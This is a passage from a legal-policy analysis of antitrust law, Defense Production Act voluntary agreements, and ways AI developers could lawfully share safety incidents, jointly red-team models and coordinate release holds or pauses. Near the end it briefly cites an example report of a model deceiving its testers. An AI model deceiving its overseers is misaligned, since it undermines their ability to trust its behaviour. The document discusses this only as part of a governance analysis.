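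The complaint made ten claims, eight under section 1 of the Sherman Act and two under California's antitrust law. Half relied on the per se rule and half on the rule of reason. CrowdStrike settled in May 2019. According to TechTarget's *NSS Labs drops antitrust suit against AMTSO, Symantec and ESET*, the settlement also ended other lawsuits between CrowdStrike and NSS Labs, which retracted a negative test result from 2017 and apologized.

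#### The argument about the 2004 act

AMTSO argued that the 2004 act barred the per se claims against it. Symantec and ESET asked the court to extend the same protection to them as members, a difficult request because the act expressly leaves participants' liability unchanged. NSS Labs replied that AMTSO was not a genuine standards body. Even if AMTSO had won this argument, the five rule-of-reason claims would have remained.

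After the hearing, the Justice Department, which was not a party, filed its *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2019), urging the court not to dismiss the claims on the basis of the act. The department focused on the safeguard of balance. AMTSO had conceded that vendors outnumbered testers among its members, and NSS Labs alleged that vendors had easily outvoted testers when AMTSO adopted the standard. The department reasoned that the other safeguards mean little when one group has overwhelming voting power, because that group can reach any threshold for consensus on its own.

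The department also wanted the court to treat the act's protection as an affirmative defense, which would require AMTSO to prove that it met the conditions. The department reasoned that an organization knows its own procedures better than an outsider does. It knew of no earlier decision that assigned the burden of proof to either side. Baron and Larouche see good reasons to put it on the plaintiff.

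That would make an early dismissal unlikely, as with any affirmative defense. AMTSO's lawyers warned in Schwabe's *Ruling Dismisses Antitrust Claims Against AMTSO* that standards bodies would have to prove at trial that they qualify. The lawyers had an interest in saying so, and a body with clear evidence might win before trial. But even an win before trial would involve the kind of expense that Congress hoped to spare organizations with small budgets.

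Baron and Larouche agree with the department that balance is essential, but think it was wrong to judge balance by counting members. If the industry has more vendors than testers, AMTSO could equalize the numbers only by excluding vendors, which would violate openness. They point instead to bylaws that required a quorum and a majority of each group to approve a testing standard. This is a good way to keep one group from outvoting the other, but the version of the bylaws they cite dates from May 2019, a year after the disputed vote, so it does not show that testers had this protection at the time.

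#### The ruling and the end of the case

On August 13, 2019, Judge Beth Labson Freeman dismissed every claim but let NSS Labs amend its complaint. She did not decide whether the 2004 act applied, saying there "may be factual issues". She noted that the standard did not prescribe a test method and dealt mainly with the information that testers and vendors exchange. This suggests she doubted that a disclosure rule was the kind of standard the act covers.

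The judge rejected the per se claims under ordinary antitrust law. Courts usually reserve the per se rule for boycotts in which dominant firms cut a competitor off from something it needs, with no plausible benefit to efficiency. NSS Labs did not compete with any of the defendants, and it had not shown that they dominated a market. The judge also found the justification in the standard's foreword plausible on its face. Other judges in the same district have preferred to wait for evidence before deciding whether the per se rule applies, so another standards body might not defeat such claims so early.

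The rule-of-reason claims failed because the complaint lacked facts. NSS Labs had not properly defined the markets, and the judge could not tell whether Symantec and ESET made up 1 percent or 100 percent of its potential vendor customers. ESET had voted against the standard, which made it an unlikely conspirator. AMTSO had only held a vote on a voluntary standard, and NSS Labs was still testing products without following it. NSS Labs also did not explain how AMTSO's adoption of the standard, rather than the vendors' alleged boycott, had injured it.

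NSS Labs filed an amended complaint in October 2019, and the defendants again moved to dismiss in November. NSS Labs dropped the case the day before its response was due, according to Wilson Sonsini, the law firm that represented Symantec. Its chief executive said that AMTSO had become more balanced during the year, while an AMTSO board member called the lawsuit "disruptive, expensive, and without merit". The litigation had lasted more than a year, and it ended without the help of the 2004 act. No court decided whether AMTSO had qualified for the act's protection.

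#### When the tested companies write the test

The case is the closest precedent for any body whose members write the standard for testing their own products, including one that AI developers might form. It suggests that such a body cannot count on the act's protection unless it can document how people outside the tested companies influenced the result. The Justice Department is still interested in who controls these organizations. MLex's *DOJ, USPTO warn of anticompetitive harm in standards-development organizations* (2025) reports that in a patent case against Samsung, the department and the patent office told the court that competition concerns are particularly acute when large companies that use a standard control the body that writes it.

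Keeping the standard voluntary helped AMTSO, but calling a standard voluntary does not guarantee protection. Baron and Larouche think the judge may have been too lenient, because a voluntary standard can become binding in practice if enough companies insist on it. ASME's boiler code was formally advisory too. If NSS Labs had shown that most vendors refused to deal with testers who rejected the standard, the vendors would have faced treble damages, with no protection from the act. AMTSO's own liability would have depended on whether it had joined in the plan or only run the vote.

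Requiring separate majorities of testers and vendors would reduce the risk that vendors impose a rule on testers. It would also let vendors veto any test they disliked, such as one with no advance notice. AMTSO's bylaws recognized only two kinds of member, testers and non-testers, so the customers who bought the software had no separate vote. ANSI asks accredited bodies to consider at least producers, users and the general interest when they define their groups. If a standard is meant to tell the public which products are safe, limiting the vote to testers and vendors excludes the people with the strongest reason to want a difficult test.

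## 2020 to 2026: Section 708 agreements in practice

Before 2020, the main users of section 708 were shipping companies. The Transportation Department sponsors two voluntary agreements with them, one for tankers and one, the Voluntary Intermodal Sealift Agreement, for cargo ships. Both are meant to give the military enough transport and refueling vessels in a major war. *Defense Production Act*, a 2025 audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), dates the agreements to the 1980s and 1990s and reports that the department renews them every five years. Transportation officials told GAO that the agreements were useful because they regularly brought the industry and military planners together. Ship owners also have a commercial reason to join the sealift agreement, because it gives them priority access to the Defense Department's peacetime cargo, according to Defense One's *Defense Business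 Brief* (2026).

Few other agencies have used section 708. GAO reviewed seven agencies with powers under the Defense Production Act. Between fiscal years 2018 and 2024, they placed more than 2.5 million priority orders, which companies must fill ahead of other business, but made only one new voluntary agreement. Five of the seven had no agreement. They told GAO they had other ways to coordinate with industry or were still working out how best to use section 708.

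### Medical supplies, 2020 to 2025

The only new agreement came from the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) during the COVID-19 pandemic. Medical supplies were short in the spring of 2020, and priority orders could not solve the shortage when several buyers had priority. GAO reports that more than ten companies with priority orders were trying to buy the same fabric, a raw material for both N95 masks and ventilators. A voluntary agreement would let the companies and the government compare needs and supplies.

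President Trump delegated the necessary power to the Secretary of Homeland Security, whose department includes FEMA, on March 27, 2020. FEMA's *Voluntary Agreement Under Section 708 of the Defense Production Act* (2020) describes the next steps. The Attorney General let FEMA start consulting companies. FEMA announced a public meeting on May 12, held it on May 21, and took comments until June 5, receiving 34. On August 17 it published the agreement, and the Justice Department published its finding that nothing less anticompetitive would achieve the agreement's purpose. The finding repeats the statutory test almost word for word.

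The agreement set up a committee with a FEMA chair but did not yet allow the companies to act together. Each kind of supply first needed its own plan of action, with a separate finding from the Justice Department. A company had to sign the agreement and then each plan it joined. FEMA (2020) scheduled the first meeting to carry out the agreement for October 13, as a two-and-a-half-hour web conference partly open to the public. A notice in the Federal Register (2020) set out the first plan, for protective equipment, in early December. Four more followed in May 2021, for diagnostic tests, drugs, medical devices and medical gases.

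#### Who could join

FEMA chose the members. To join, a company or association needed relevant resources or expertise and an invitation from the committee's chair. MedTech Dive reported that AdvaMed, a trade association for medical device makers, had asked FEMA to include it as a party. FEMA replied only that it would invite relevant organizations.

Members paid their own costs and could leave on 15 days' notice. FEMA or the Attorney General could remove a member at any time. FEMA promised to announce when a member joined or left and to publish a list of members every year, so outsiders could see which competitors were taking part.

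#### What the companies could discuss

The four later plans, published in the Federal Register (2021), show how FEMA tried to keep the discussions narrow. The testing plan provided for six subcommittees. One would decide which items were needed, and the other five would deal separately with laboratory tests, point-of-care tests, home tests, swabs, and transport media together with pipette tips. A swab maker would therefore have no reason to join a discussion of home tests. FEMA could add a subcommittee only for one well-defined item, and only if the first subcommittee recommended it.

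In normal conditions the companies mostly gave advice. They could help FEMA identify shortages, check forecasts of demand, and rank types of customer by urgency. They could help allocate supplies only in "exigent circumstances", when the market probably could not fill a shortage in time and immediate, substantial harm was likely. Even then, FEMA made the allocation decisions. The Justice Department was supposed to review and agree to these emergency steps "in all possible instances", which allowed FEMA to act without the Department when time was short.

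Suppose a hospital needs 30,000 test kits, fears a shortage, and orders 30,000 from each of three distributors. Together the distributors see demand for 90,000. They could find the duplicates by comparing order books, but competitors who do that and then agree on who will supply whom take a large antitrust risk. Under the plan, each distributor could send its orders to FEMA, which would find the duplicates and direct the other 60,000 kits to hospitals that needed them.

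Members generally sent sensitive information, such as prices, inventories and customer lists, to FEMA, not to one another. FEMA could ask them to share it directly only in exigent circumstances, when sending it through FEMA was impractical or would endanger the result. FEMA then had to limit the exchange to the members who needed the data. The Justice Department and the FTC could review the data safeguards beforehand and audit them. Members had to send the data by secure means, such as encrypted files, and keep their records for five years.

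The plans limited the antitrust defense to actions taken "at the direction and under the active supervision of FEMA". This is stricter than section 708, which requires officials to supervise the agreement or plan but not to direct each action. A distributor that spotted a duplicate order and worked with a competitor to reroute the kits before FEMA told them to might have had no defense.

The public saw little of this work. FEMA closed a set of implementing meetings in December 2020 under exemptions in the federal open-meetings law (Federal Register, 2020). This probably made the companies more willing to talk, but outsiders had to rely on antitrust officials to notice any abuse.

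#### What the agreement achieved

FEMA (2021) called the agreement the first operational use of the voluntary agreement power and only the second voluntary agreement implemented since 1950. That account is hard to reconcile with the two shipping agreements, or with the Federal Reserve's program, under which lenders turned down loans in 1951.

GAO's account is less favorable. FEMA officials and industry representatives told its auditors that the agreement was well intended but came too late to have a meaningful impact, and that it duplicated other efforts. The dates support their view that it came too late. Under Project Airbridge, FEMA brought in more than 1.1 billion pieces of medical supplies on 249 flights between March 29 and June 30, 2020, and the agreement took effect seven weeks after the last flight landed.

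The agreement was due to expire on August 17, 2025, and FEMA does not appear to have renewed it. FEMA's *Voluntary Agreement With Private Industry To Respond To Pandemics* (2021) described it as a five-year arrangement that would also cover other public health emergencies, so it might have helped in a later one. If it has lapsed, the government would have to negotiate a new agreement in the next pandemic, with the same delays unless Congress or FEMA changes the process.

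### Nuclear fuel, 2025 to 2026

The Energy Department's consortium of nuclear fuel companies began with *Reinvigorating the Nuclear Industrial Base*, an executive order that President Trump signed in May 2025. The administration saw American dependence on foreign enriched uranium as a threat. Making reactor fuel takes several stages, including mining, conversion, enrichment and fabrication. A company has little reason to build an enrichment plant unless others will supply the uranium and buy the product. Coordination could help each company invest with more confidence that the others will too.

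The department first wrote its own rules, now in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Implementing Voluntary Agreements Under the Defense Production Act* (2025). They mostly repeat section 708, but some provisions show how the department expects to run an agreement:

- The department's proposal to the Attorney General must name the proposed participants and give the factual basis for the finding of a threat to national defense.
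- A company can meet department officials alone to hand over information without the usual notices, as long as the Attorney General and the FTC promptly get a copy.
- Participants must keep for five years any communications with one another, or with anyone else in their industry, about carrying out the agreement.
- The rules override any conflicting term in an agreement and supply any required term that it leaves out.

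The rules apply only to agreements with domestic nuclear energy companies, so the department could not use them for makers of electrical transformers, for example. They also describe the purpose of an agreement as developing preparedness programs and "expanding productive capacity and supply". The Energy Department has thus restored in its own rules a limit that Congress removed from section 708 in 2009.

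The Energy Department's rulemaking may have created a legal weakness. Section 708 requires the sponsor to publish a proposed rule and take comments, but the department published an interim rule on August 25, 2025, that took effect on September 24, the day comments were due. A plaintiff could argue that the companies had acted under invalid rules. Section 707 protects people who obey a rule that a court later strikes down, but it might not help the companies in an antitrust case, because the U.S. Code's *Voluntary agreements and plans of action* makes subsection (j) the Act's only antitrust defense.

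#### Approval and monitoring

In 2025, the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division made the required finding for the first version of the agreement in the department's *Notice Pursuant to the Defense Production Act of 1950*. The companies and the Energy Department then revised the agreement and prepared plans of action. The antitrust division approved the revised agreement and the plans in April 2026, according to a Justice Department press release.

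Together the documents cover the whole fuel supply chain, from mining and milling to the recycling and reprocessing of used fuel. Unlike an agreement among direct competitors only, the consortium may therefore include an enrichment company's suppliers and customers as well as its rivals. Each relationship carries its own risk. For instance, two enrichment companies might learn each other's expansion plans, while a buyer might learn what its supplier charges someone else.

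The Justice Department will lead the monitoring, together with the FTC and the Energy Department. It praised the companies for "staying within the bounds of antitrust law", but it is too early to judge the results. Ted Garrish, the assistant secretary for nuclear energy, was still looking forward to "rapid progress on near term goals" when the approval came out.

### Munitions, 2026

The Pentagon wants to use section 708 to speed up weapons production. In a June 11, 2026 memo (Federal Register, 2026), President Trump cited "systemic constraints in the munitions industrial base", including limited capacity, fragile supply chains and long waits for parts. He delegated to the Secretary of Defense ("Secretary of War" in the memo) the power to arrange voluntary agreements and plans of action.

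Michael Cadenazzi, the Pentagon's head of industrial base policy, explained the plan five days later at a Washington think tank. He wanted competing companies to meet and discuss electronics, rocket motors and ammonium perchlorate, a chemical in solid rocket fuel. He said the companies would be able to work together, or "essentially collude, for want of a better term". He also hoped to bring in tire makers, and told the audience to expect more agreements because he wanted a lasting capability.

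The phrase appears in the headline of Roque (2026), *Pentagon aims to sidestep potential 'collusion' through Defense Production Act*. It describes section 708 poorly, since companies have to stay within a text that the Attorney General has approved. A plaintiff's lawyer could also quote it later to attack a company's defense, which fails if the company acted for the purpose of violating the antitrust laws. But a remark by the official who invited the company to join would prove little about the company's own purpose.

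It is unclear how much these agreements would add. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Taps Defense Act to Boost Stockpiles Worn by Iran War* (2026) noted that the memo did not say how the agreements would go beyond the Pentagon's existing work with contractors such as Lockheed Martin and RTX. Roque mentions other tools already in use, including deals in which companies invest in their own factories and a $1 billion government investment in a rocket motor maker.

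By September 2026, the Pentagon had also directly asked munitions makers to submit plans within 21 days for faster production and delivery. It would not disclose their answers, according to *The Pentagon asked industry how fast it could make more weapons* (Oliverio, 2026). A company can answer such a request by itself with little antitrust risk. A voluntary agreement becomes useful when the companies' plans conflict, for example when three missile makers all plan to buy the same supplier's entire output of rocket motors.

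As of early December 2026, the Pentagon does not appear to have published rules for these agreements or won approval for one.

### How long approval takes

None of the three sponsors moved quickly. The table counts from the month when each agency started work or received its instructions.

| | FEMA | Energy Department | Pentagon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | April 2020 | May 2025 | September 2025 |
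| First agreement approved | August 2020 | 2025 | None known |
| First plan of action approved | December 2020 | By April 2026 | None known |
| Time from start to first plan | About 8 months | Up to 11 months | More than 14 months so far |

FEMA was fastest, acting in an emergency with rules already in place. By Cadenazzi's account, the Pentagon needed nine months just to get the President's finding, the first step in the statute.

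The waiting periods in section 708 explain little of the delay in 2020, although FEMA officials partly blamed them and FEMA asked Congress in November 2024 to relax them in emergencies. FEMA had to consult the antitrust agencies ten days before approaching companies and give seven days' notice of its public meeting, a total of 17 days. The longest gap was the 73 days between the end of the comment period and the publication of the agreement, when the statute required no wait. During that time FEMA was drafting the text, and the Justice Department had to make its finding. Another 57 days passed between publication and the first meeting to carry out the agreement.

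Section 708 allows a sponsor to draft an agreement before a crisis, which could save more time but would not remove every delay. FEMA's later plans came out nine months after the agreement they fell under, because each product needed its own plan.

### The work for government staff

Running an agreement takes many officials who understand both the industry and antitrust law. FEMA needed a senior executive to chair the main committee and other executives to chair the subcommittees, including six for diagnostic tests. Its staff also had to handle the meetings and notices that section 708 requires, protect the companies' data, and decide which actions to direct.

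In 2020, FEMA handled a record 230 presidentially declared emergencies and major disasters, up from a previous high of 128. The Congressional Research Service reports that FEMA said it may have lacked enough trained staff to manage its Defense Production Act work during the pandemic, which may have confused other agencies. Nobody appears to have published what the voluntary agreement cost to run.

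The staffing problem also affects the companies' legal protection, since their defense depends on active supervision. A court might not have accepted that one tired official watching five subcommittees met that requirement.

### Expanding supply or restricting it

The four approved agreements are meant to increase supply or make it available where the government needs it most. The shipping agreements give the military access to vessels, FEMA's plans were meant to produce more medical goods, and the nuclear agreement is meant to produce more fuel. The Pentagon wants more munitions. None of them calls for competitors to reduce their total output.

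FEMA's allocation power comes closest to a restriction. If FEMA sent a distributor's test kits to a hospital in Houston, a customer in Denver might go without. But the power was meant to divide a limited supply, and the plans also called for members to maximize production and preserve competition as far as possible.

The Federal Reserve's 1951 credit program is still the clearest example of a restrictive agreement. Section 708 no longer requires that an agreement expand supply, so a sponsor could propose one that holds products back, such as a release hold on AI models. The sponsor would have no recent example to follow, and the Attorney General would have to accept a harm to customers that the other agreements were meant to relieve.

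### The defense in court

No reported court decision appears to have tested the subsection (j) defense under any of these agreements. The FEMA agreement may have produced too little joint activity to provoke a lawsuit. The nuclear consortium is still new, and the Pentagon has no agreement for anyone to challenge. The shipping agreements have lasted for decades, but their members mainly prepare for a war that would require mass mobilization.

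Companies therefore still don't know how much supervision a court would require, or how closely their conduct must match the approved text. The federal government is unlikely to sue over conduct that its officials approved and directed. Customers, excluded competitors and state attorneys general don't have that reason to hold back, and a company they sued would have no precedent to rely on.

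## 2021 to mid-2026: Applying the three statutes to an AI safety consortium

Several years before Congress had a bill on antitrust and AI cooperation, Hua and Belfield (2021), in *AI & Antitrust*, examined fourteen kinds of cooperation under European Union law rather than the three statutes. These included everyday matters, such as exchanging information and setting standards, and promises for the future, such as the clause in OpenAI's charter that commits the company to stop competing with and start assisting a safety-conscious rival that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. Hua and Belfield thought careful structuring could keep all of them clear of serious legal trouble. EU law applies to American developers with European customers, with fines of up to 10 percent of worldwide turnover, and none of the American safe harbors would protect a consortium from it.

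O'Keefe (2021), in *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation*, drew on cases about doctors, dentists and engineers to look for a way around the US per se rule. Courts have sometimes applied the rule of reason to a profession's code of ethics when a professional body issued it, it did not directly affect prices or the level of output, and it corrected a market failure, such as patients knowing less than their dentists. O'Keefe suggested that AI engineers could adopt a code against building unsafe AI, since they know better than their customers whether a system is safe. Danger to people other than customers would not help justify the code, because the benefit has to go to customers.

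O'Keefe presented this only as a plausible argument, and the closest precedent is discouraging. In 1983 a federal appeals court declined to apply the per se rule to the American Medical Association's boycott of chiropractors, which the association defended as respect for scientific method, but the association later lost under the rule of reason. Another problem is that a code of ethics would bind engineers, while a release hold has to bind the companies that sell the models.

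### Coordinated pausing

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett made the problem concrete in 2023 with a scheme they called coordinated pausing. As Felstead summarizes it, the scheme has five steps:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails, its developer stops training it, stops developing and deploying similar models, and publishes no related research.
3. Other developers receive notice of the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
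4. Researchers analyze the capability, and developers put precautions in place.
5. Developers resume work once they reach set safety thresholds.

Coordinated pausing goes further than the consortium's release hold, which only keeps models off the market. Alaga and Schuett described four versions of it, and the antitrust risk depends on what the developers promise.

| Version | What developers promise | Antitrust risk |
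|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nothing; they pause under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | By contract with one another, to commission outside tests, report failures and pause | High, with a real chance of per se condemnation |
| Mutual auditor | By separate contracts with one auditor, to pause when the auditor reports any developer's failure | Somewhat lower |
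| Pausing requirement | Nothing; a law or regulation makes them pause | None for obeying the law |

Separate contracts with an auditor would not hide the developers' agreement for long. Since a 1939 case about film distributors, courts have been willing to infer a conspiracy when competitors made parallel deals with a common partner and each knew the others had the same offer. Under these contracts, a developer would shelve a sound product because a rival's model had failed a test, which makes commercial sense only if the rival has promised to do the same.

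Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety work, proposed a statutory safe harbor in April 2023, according to Manifold's *Will the US create an antitrust safe harbor for AI safety*. Other people working on AI governance pointed to section 708 of the Defense Production Act as a possible legal basis for a coordinated pause. They were thinking about the Act because President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI had used other parts of it to make developers report on their most powerful models. Felstead's 2025 paper, the longest American treatment of the subject, mentions section 708 only as a topic for future work.

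### What developers already share

Meanwhile, the developers had begun to cooperate without any new law. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit that supports independent safety research. In March 2025 it announced an information-sharing agreement among its members, though Felstead found very few public details about how the sharing works. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, an essay in Just Security, reports that neither SpaceXAI nor any startup is a member. Its authors also drafted one of the proposed exemptions.

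The Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, has testified that antitrust law limits what the members discuss. His example was distillation, in which one company trains a model on the outputs of another company's model. He said members had talked cautiously about how to identify it but "have not had a conversation about how to counter it".

That is better evidence than Congress had when it passed the research act in 1984. But Meserole represents companies that would benefit from an exemption, and Just Security accepts that commercial pressure and personal rivalries may also keep the companies from collaborating. The International Center for Law & Economics argued in 2026 that the harm appears mainly in collaborations that never happen. That is plausible, but it makes the harm very hard to measure.

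### The four activities under each statute

The table applies the three statutes to the four-developer consortium.

| Activity | NCRPA | SDOAA | Section 708 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing reports of incidents and vulnerabilities | Fits, as an exchange of research information, if the reports leave out unnecessary commercial details | Covers only exchanges that a standards body needs in order to write or apply a standard | Possible, but the Attorney General may think a sponsored agreement unnecessary |
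| Jointly testing unreleased models | Fits best, because the definition covers experiments and the testing of prototypes | Covers only a standards body's testing against its own standard | Possible, with the same doubt |
| Writing a test standard and certifying models | Writing the test fits; certifying models for the market is uncertain | Fits if an open and balanced body does the work, but its members stay exposed to treble damages | Possible as part of an approved plan |
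| Release hold | Falls under several exclusions | Gives developers no protection for their own agreement | Conceivable if the government finds a threat, starts the agreement and supervises it |

#### Research and testing

Felstead expects the NCRPA to cover joint red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and exchanges of technical benchmarks. He relies partly on the act's reference to testing "models". Congress had physical models in mind in 1984, but an unreleased AI model is a prototype in the ordinary sense, and the act separately covers the systematic study of phenomena.

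At least one AI group already uses the act. MLCommons, an association that develops benchmarks for AI systems, notified the agencies of membership changes in August 2025, according to the Department of Justice's *Notice Pursuant to the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993* (2025). It had filed another notification in February so that plaintiffs could recover only actual damages, according to the department's notice at the time. A safety consortium could file similar notifications, but its work would be more sensitive, because a week with a competitor's unreleased model reveals much more about that competitor's plans than a benchmark score does.

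Incident reports need careful drafting. The act excludes exchanges about production outside the venture unless the venture reasonably requires them, and a report on why a commercial model misbehaved may have to explain how its developer trained it. If the members named the study of such incidents as a purpose of the venture, they would have a good argument that the training details are necessary, although a launch date or a customer list would still be hard to justify.

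The release hold does not qualify under the act, which excludes agreements that restrict what members provide and what they produce outside the venture. Coordinated pausing would also fall under another exclusion because it stops members from doing their own research and sharing the results.

#### Standards and certification

The SDOAA could protect a body that writes the test and checks models against it, but probably not one that four developers run alone. That body would fail the openness requirement by excluding a fifth developer, and the balance requirement by excluding the people who buy the models or could be harmed by them. Its membership would resemble that of the antivirus standards group in *NSS Labs* without the independent testers.

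The developers could take the project to an accredited standards organization instead. They would lose control of its content and schedule, and they would still owe treble damages if they rigged the result.

Felstead suggests in a footnote that a mutual auditor might count as a standards body. An auditor that set its thresholds through open procedures might well qualify, but the promise to pause would still be the developers' own conduct, and the SDOAA does not change their liability.

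A standard can have some of the effect of a hold without any such promise. In a passage that O'Keefe quotes from *Allied Tube*, the Supreme Court observed that agreeing on a product standard is implicitly agreeing not to make, distribute or buy certain products. If a model fails the test and gets no certificate, cautious customers will avoid it, but its developer can still release it. The members' lawyers would much prefer this to a hold. However, it offers little protection when a model's most dangerous users would not care whether it had a certificate.

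#### Government-sponsored agreements

Section 708 could in principle cover all four activities, but the Attorney General has to find the agreement necessary, so the activities that threaten competition least may be the hardest to get approved. Developers already exchange safety information through the Frontier Model Forum, and an official could reasonably ask why they need a sponsored agreement to do it. A hold meets this requirement more easily, because no developer can keep its rivals' models off the market alone.

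A Just Security essay describes a situation that would suit section 708, although the essay does not discuss that section. A 2026 executive order asked developers to let the government review new frontier models for 30 days before release, and officials had reportedly considered 90. A developer that offered 90 days on its own would fall behind its competitors. An agency that wanted 90 days from every developer could sponsor an agreement under which they all wait. Officials would examine the models during that time, which would help satisfy the active supervision requirement.

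The Justice Department's antitrust division would have to be persuaded. Gail Slater, then its head, rejected the idea of exempting AI firms on national security grounds, according to MLex's *US DOJ's Slater sees no antitrust exemption for AI firms*. She was talking about companies that argue they are important, whereas under section 708 the government decides that there is a threat. The division also approved the first nuclear fuel agreement in 2025, so it does not oppose section 708 as such.

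### Whether "national defense" can cover an agreement to produce less

Since 2009, a section 708 agreement has not had to increase supply, and national defense includes protecting critical infrastructure. If a test showed that a model could break into the controllers that run water treatment plants, keeping that model and similar ones off the market until utilities installed a fix would protect critical infrastructure, even though it would not increase production.

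The finding of a threat would not be hard to make, because a possible threat is enough. The government has already treated AI models as a security matter. In 2026 it put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models for 18 days because of concerns about their capabilities, according to Just Security.

There are good arguments on the other side. An agreement has to "help provide for the national defense", and to provide for something usually means to supply it. The section's heading still mentions expanding production, and none of the recent agreements calls for competitors to produce less. A court may use a heading to interpret unclear text but not to override clear text, and lawyers could dispute whether this text is clear.

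Both sides could cite the Federal Reserve's 1951 lending program. Opponents of a hold would point out that Congress soon barred voluntary credit agreements. Supporters would reply that Congress had to bar them by name because the section's general wording covered them, and that it has never barred an agreement to hold back a dangerous product.

Since 2022, the Supreme Court has also required agencies to show clear authority from Congress before they exercise powers of vast economic importance. A voluntary agreement among four companies stretches an agency's authority less than a regulation that binds a whole industry, but a long hold on the leading models could affect most of the economy's AI supply.

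Section 708 can probably support a short hold that responds to an identified threat and ends when the fix is in place, but it is a poor basis for a general slowdown meant to give safety research time to catch up. The sponsor would struggle to name the defense program the slowdown served, and the Attorney General would have no obvious way to judge how much delay was necessary.

Timing is also a problem, even for the short hold. FEMA needed about eight months to get its first plan of action approved during the pandemic. A consortium would therefore need an agreement and a plan approved in advance, with a failed test as the trigger. The Attorney General would then have to decide how much harm to competition was acceptable before anyone knew which model would fail, or why.

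### Felstead's exception for safety pauses

Felstead proposes amending the NCRPA instead. Congress would permit restrictions on output that are demonstrably linked to reducing a risk, if the companies agree on them through a transparent, time-limited and reviewable process. Companies could adopt these restrictions only in response to specific triggers, such as a newly discovered vulnerability or a dangerous ability that emerges in a model.

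The amendment would have to do more than make an exception to the act's exclusion of output restrictions, which Felstead describes as the obstacle. A hold or pause falls under separate exclusions for what members provide and what they produce, and coordinated pausing also falls under one for what research they do and share. An exception to only one of these would leave the agreement outside the act.

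Even a complete exception would give the developers too little protection. It would exempt the hold from the per se rule and, with a valid notification, from treble damages. But under *Professional Engineers*, a court still could not count the cyberattacks the hold prevented as a benefit, and few boards would approve a hold that might make their companies liable for all their customers' losses. Congress would also have to tell courts to count the reduction of specified risks as a benefit, or let developers raise a properly reviewed hold as a defense.

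Felstead does not settle who would review. The NCRPA does not provide a reviewer, because the agencies only receive and publish notices under it. A reviewer would need the technical skill to judge whether a fault was real and the authority to end the hold once the developer had fixed it. If an agency took on that job, the amended NCRPA would start to resemble section 708 and would require much of the same staffing. If the developers chose a private reviewer, a court might question its independence.

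He offers these ideas as starting points. One clear advantage of the proposal over section 708 is that developers could begin a hold themselves, without waiting for a President to find a threat to national defense.

### Using the statutes together

A consortium would not need new legislation if it used each statute for the work it fits. The four developers would notify the agencies of a research venture covering incident reports and joint testing. An accredited standards organization would write the test standard and certify models against it. A federal agency would sponsor a standing section 708 agreement for holds.

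The handoffs between these arrangements would be the weak points. When the research venture finds that a model can attack water plants, its members should send the result to the model's developer and to the agency without discussing among themselves what to do about it. The agency would then call a supervised meeting under the approved plan, where the developers would agree on the hold. If two of them settled the matter by telephone the night before, the NCRPA would not cover their agreement, because it would restrict products. Section 708 probably would not cover it either, because the call was unsupervised.

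Even if the developers followed the rules carefully, a plaintiff could present the whole arrangement as one scheme to control releases, with the testing venture as its first stage. The developers would answer that each stage had its own rules and records. They would have to maintain those separate records, and employees who moved between groups would have to keep track of which rules applied. This would be manageable for large developers but probably not for a startup with two lawyers.

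The most important part of the combination also depends entirely on the government. If no agency sponsors an agreement, the developers have protected testing and a respectable standard, but they have no safe way to act together when a model fails.

### Whether contracts and notices are too slow

Just Security argues that the older tools are poorly suited to AI research, even where they apply. A researcher who finds a flaw may need to call a counterpart at another company the same day. Formal contracts often don't suit such contact, so the NCRPA's notification procedure is generally unavailable. The Justice Department and the FTC can advise on a particular plan, but that often takes months.

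The text of the NCRPA supports part of this complaint. As Felstead points out, the definition of a joint venture seems broad enough for informal cooperation, but the rule-of-reason guarantee protects only people "making or performing a contract". The guarantee doesn't cover two researchers who start talking without a contract, and they also have no written agreement to notify.

But companies that expect to work together can sign one contract in advance, and it could cover years of calls between researchers. The act lets them begin before they file a notice, which is due within 90 days of signing. The members of the Frontier Model Forum have already signed an agreement to share information, so they are able to agree on a contract. The objection is stronger when something unexpected happens, because a new kind of risk may fall outside the description in the notice, and the company with the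 vital information may be a startup that never joined.

Another reply is that most of these calls are lawful anyway. Felstead thinks courts would probably uphold most safety cooperation, and even Just Security presumes that existing law permits some sharing of information about security risks. Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024) argues that developers can work on safety if they exclude prices, output and business plans. On this view, the main obstacle is cautious legal advice, and the easiest remedy would be a clear statement from the antitrust agencies.

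The agencies have moved slowly. In December 2024 they withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration among competitors. In those guidelines, they had promised not to challenge most groups with a combined market share of 20 percent or less, or joint research that faced at least three independent rival efforts. The leading AI developers would rarely have met either test, but the guidelines at least explained how officials would reason.

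The Department of Justice (2026) and the FTC invited comments on new guidance until April 24, 2026. The Mercatus Center, a research center at George Mason University, asked for lenient treatment of joint AI research that precedes commercial products, arguing that no firm can capture the full value of a basic discovery. The agencies had issued no guidance on AI security risks when the Just Security essay appeared that summer. Such guidance would not bind customers or state attorneys general, and it could hardly make a release hold legally safe.

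### The cybersecurity exemption of 2015

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 offers a simpler model. Companies had been afraid to warn competitors about hackers, and in April 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC issued a joint statement that antitrust law should not prevent such warnings. Enough doubt remained that Congress passed the act 20 months later.

The act's antitrust exemption lets private companies exchange a "cyber threat indicator", such as a description of a method of attack, or a defensive measure. They may also help one another prevent, investigate or mitigate a threat. They must act for a cybersecurity purpose, but they do not need a contract, a notice, a sponsor or official approval beforehand. The act does not permit price fixing, market allocation, boycotts, or exchanges of price information, customer lists or competitive plans.

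A bank's security engineer can therefore send a competitor the address of a server that is attacking both banks and discuss how to block it. If the engineer adds next month's loan rates, the exemption does not cover that part of the message.

The same rule would already protect some communication between AI developers. A warning that hackers have broken into one company's servers to steal a model would clearly qualify. A report that a model deceived its testers probably would not, because nobody attacked an information system. Felstead sees some merit in the argument that the current wording covers relevant safety research, but he would rather have Congress say so.

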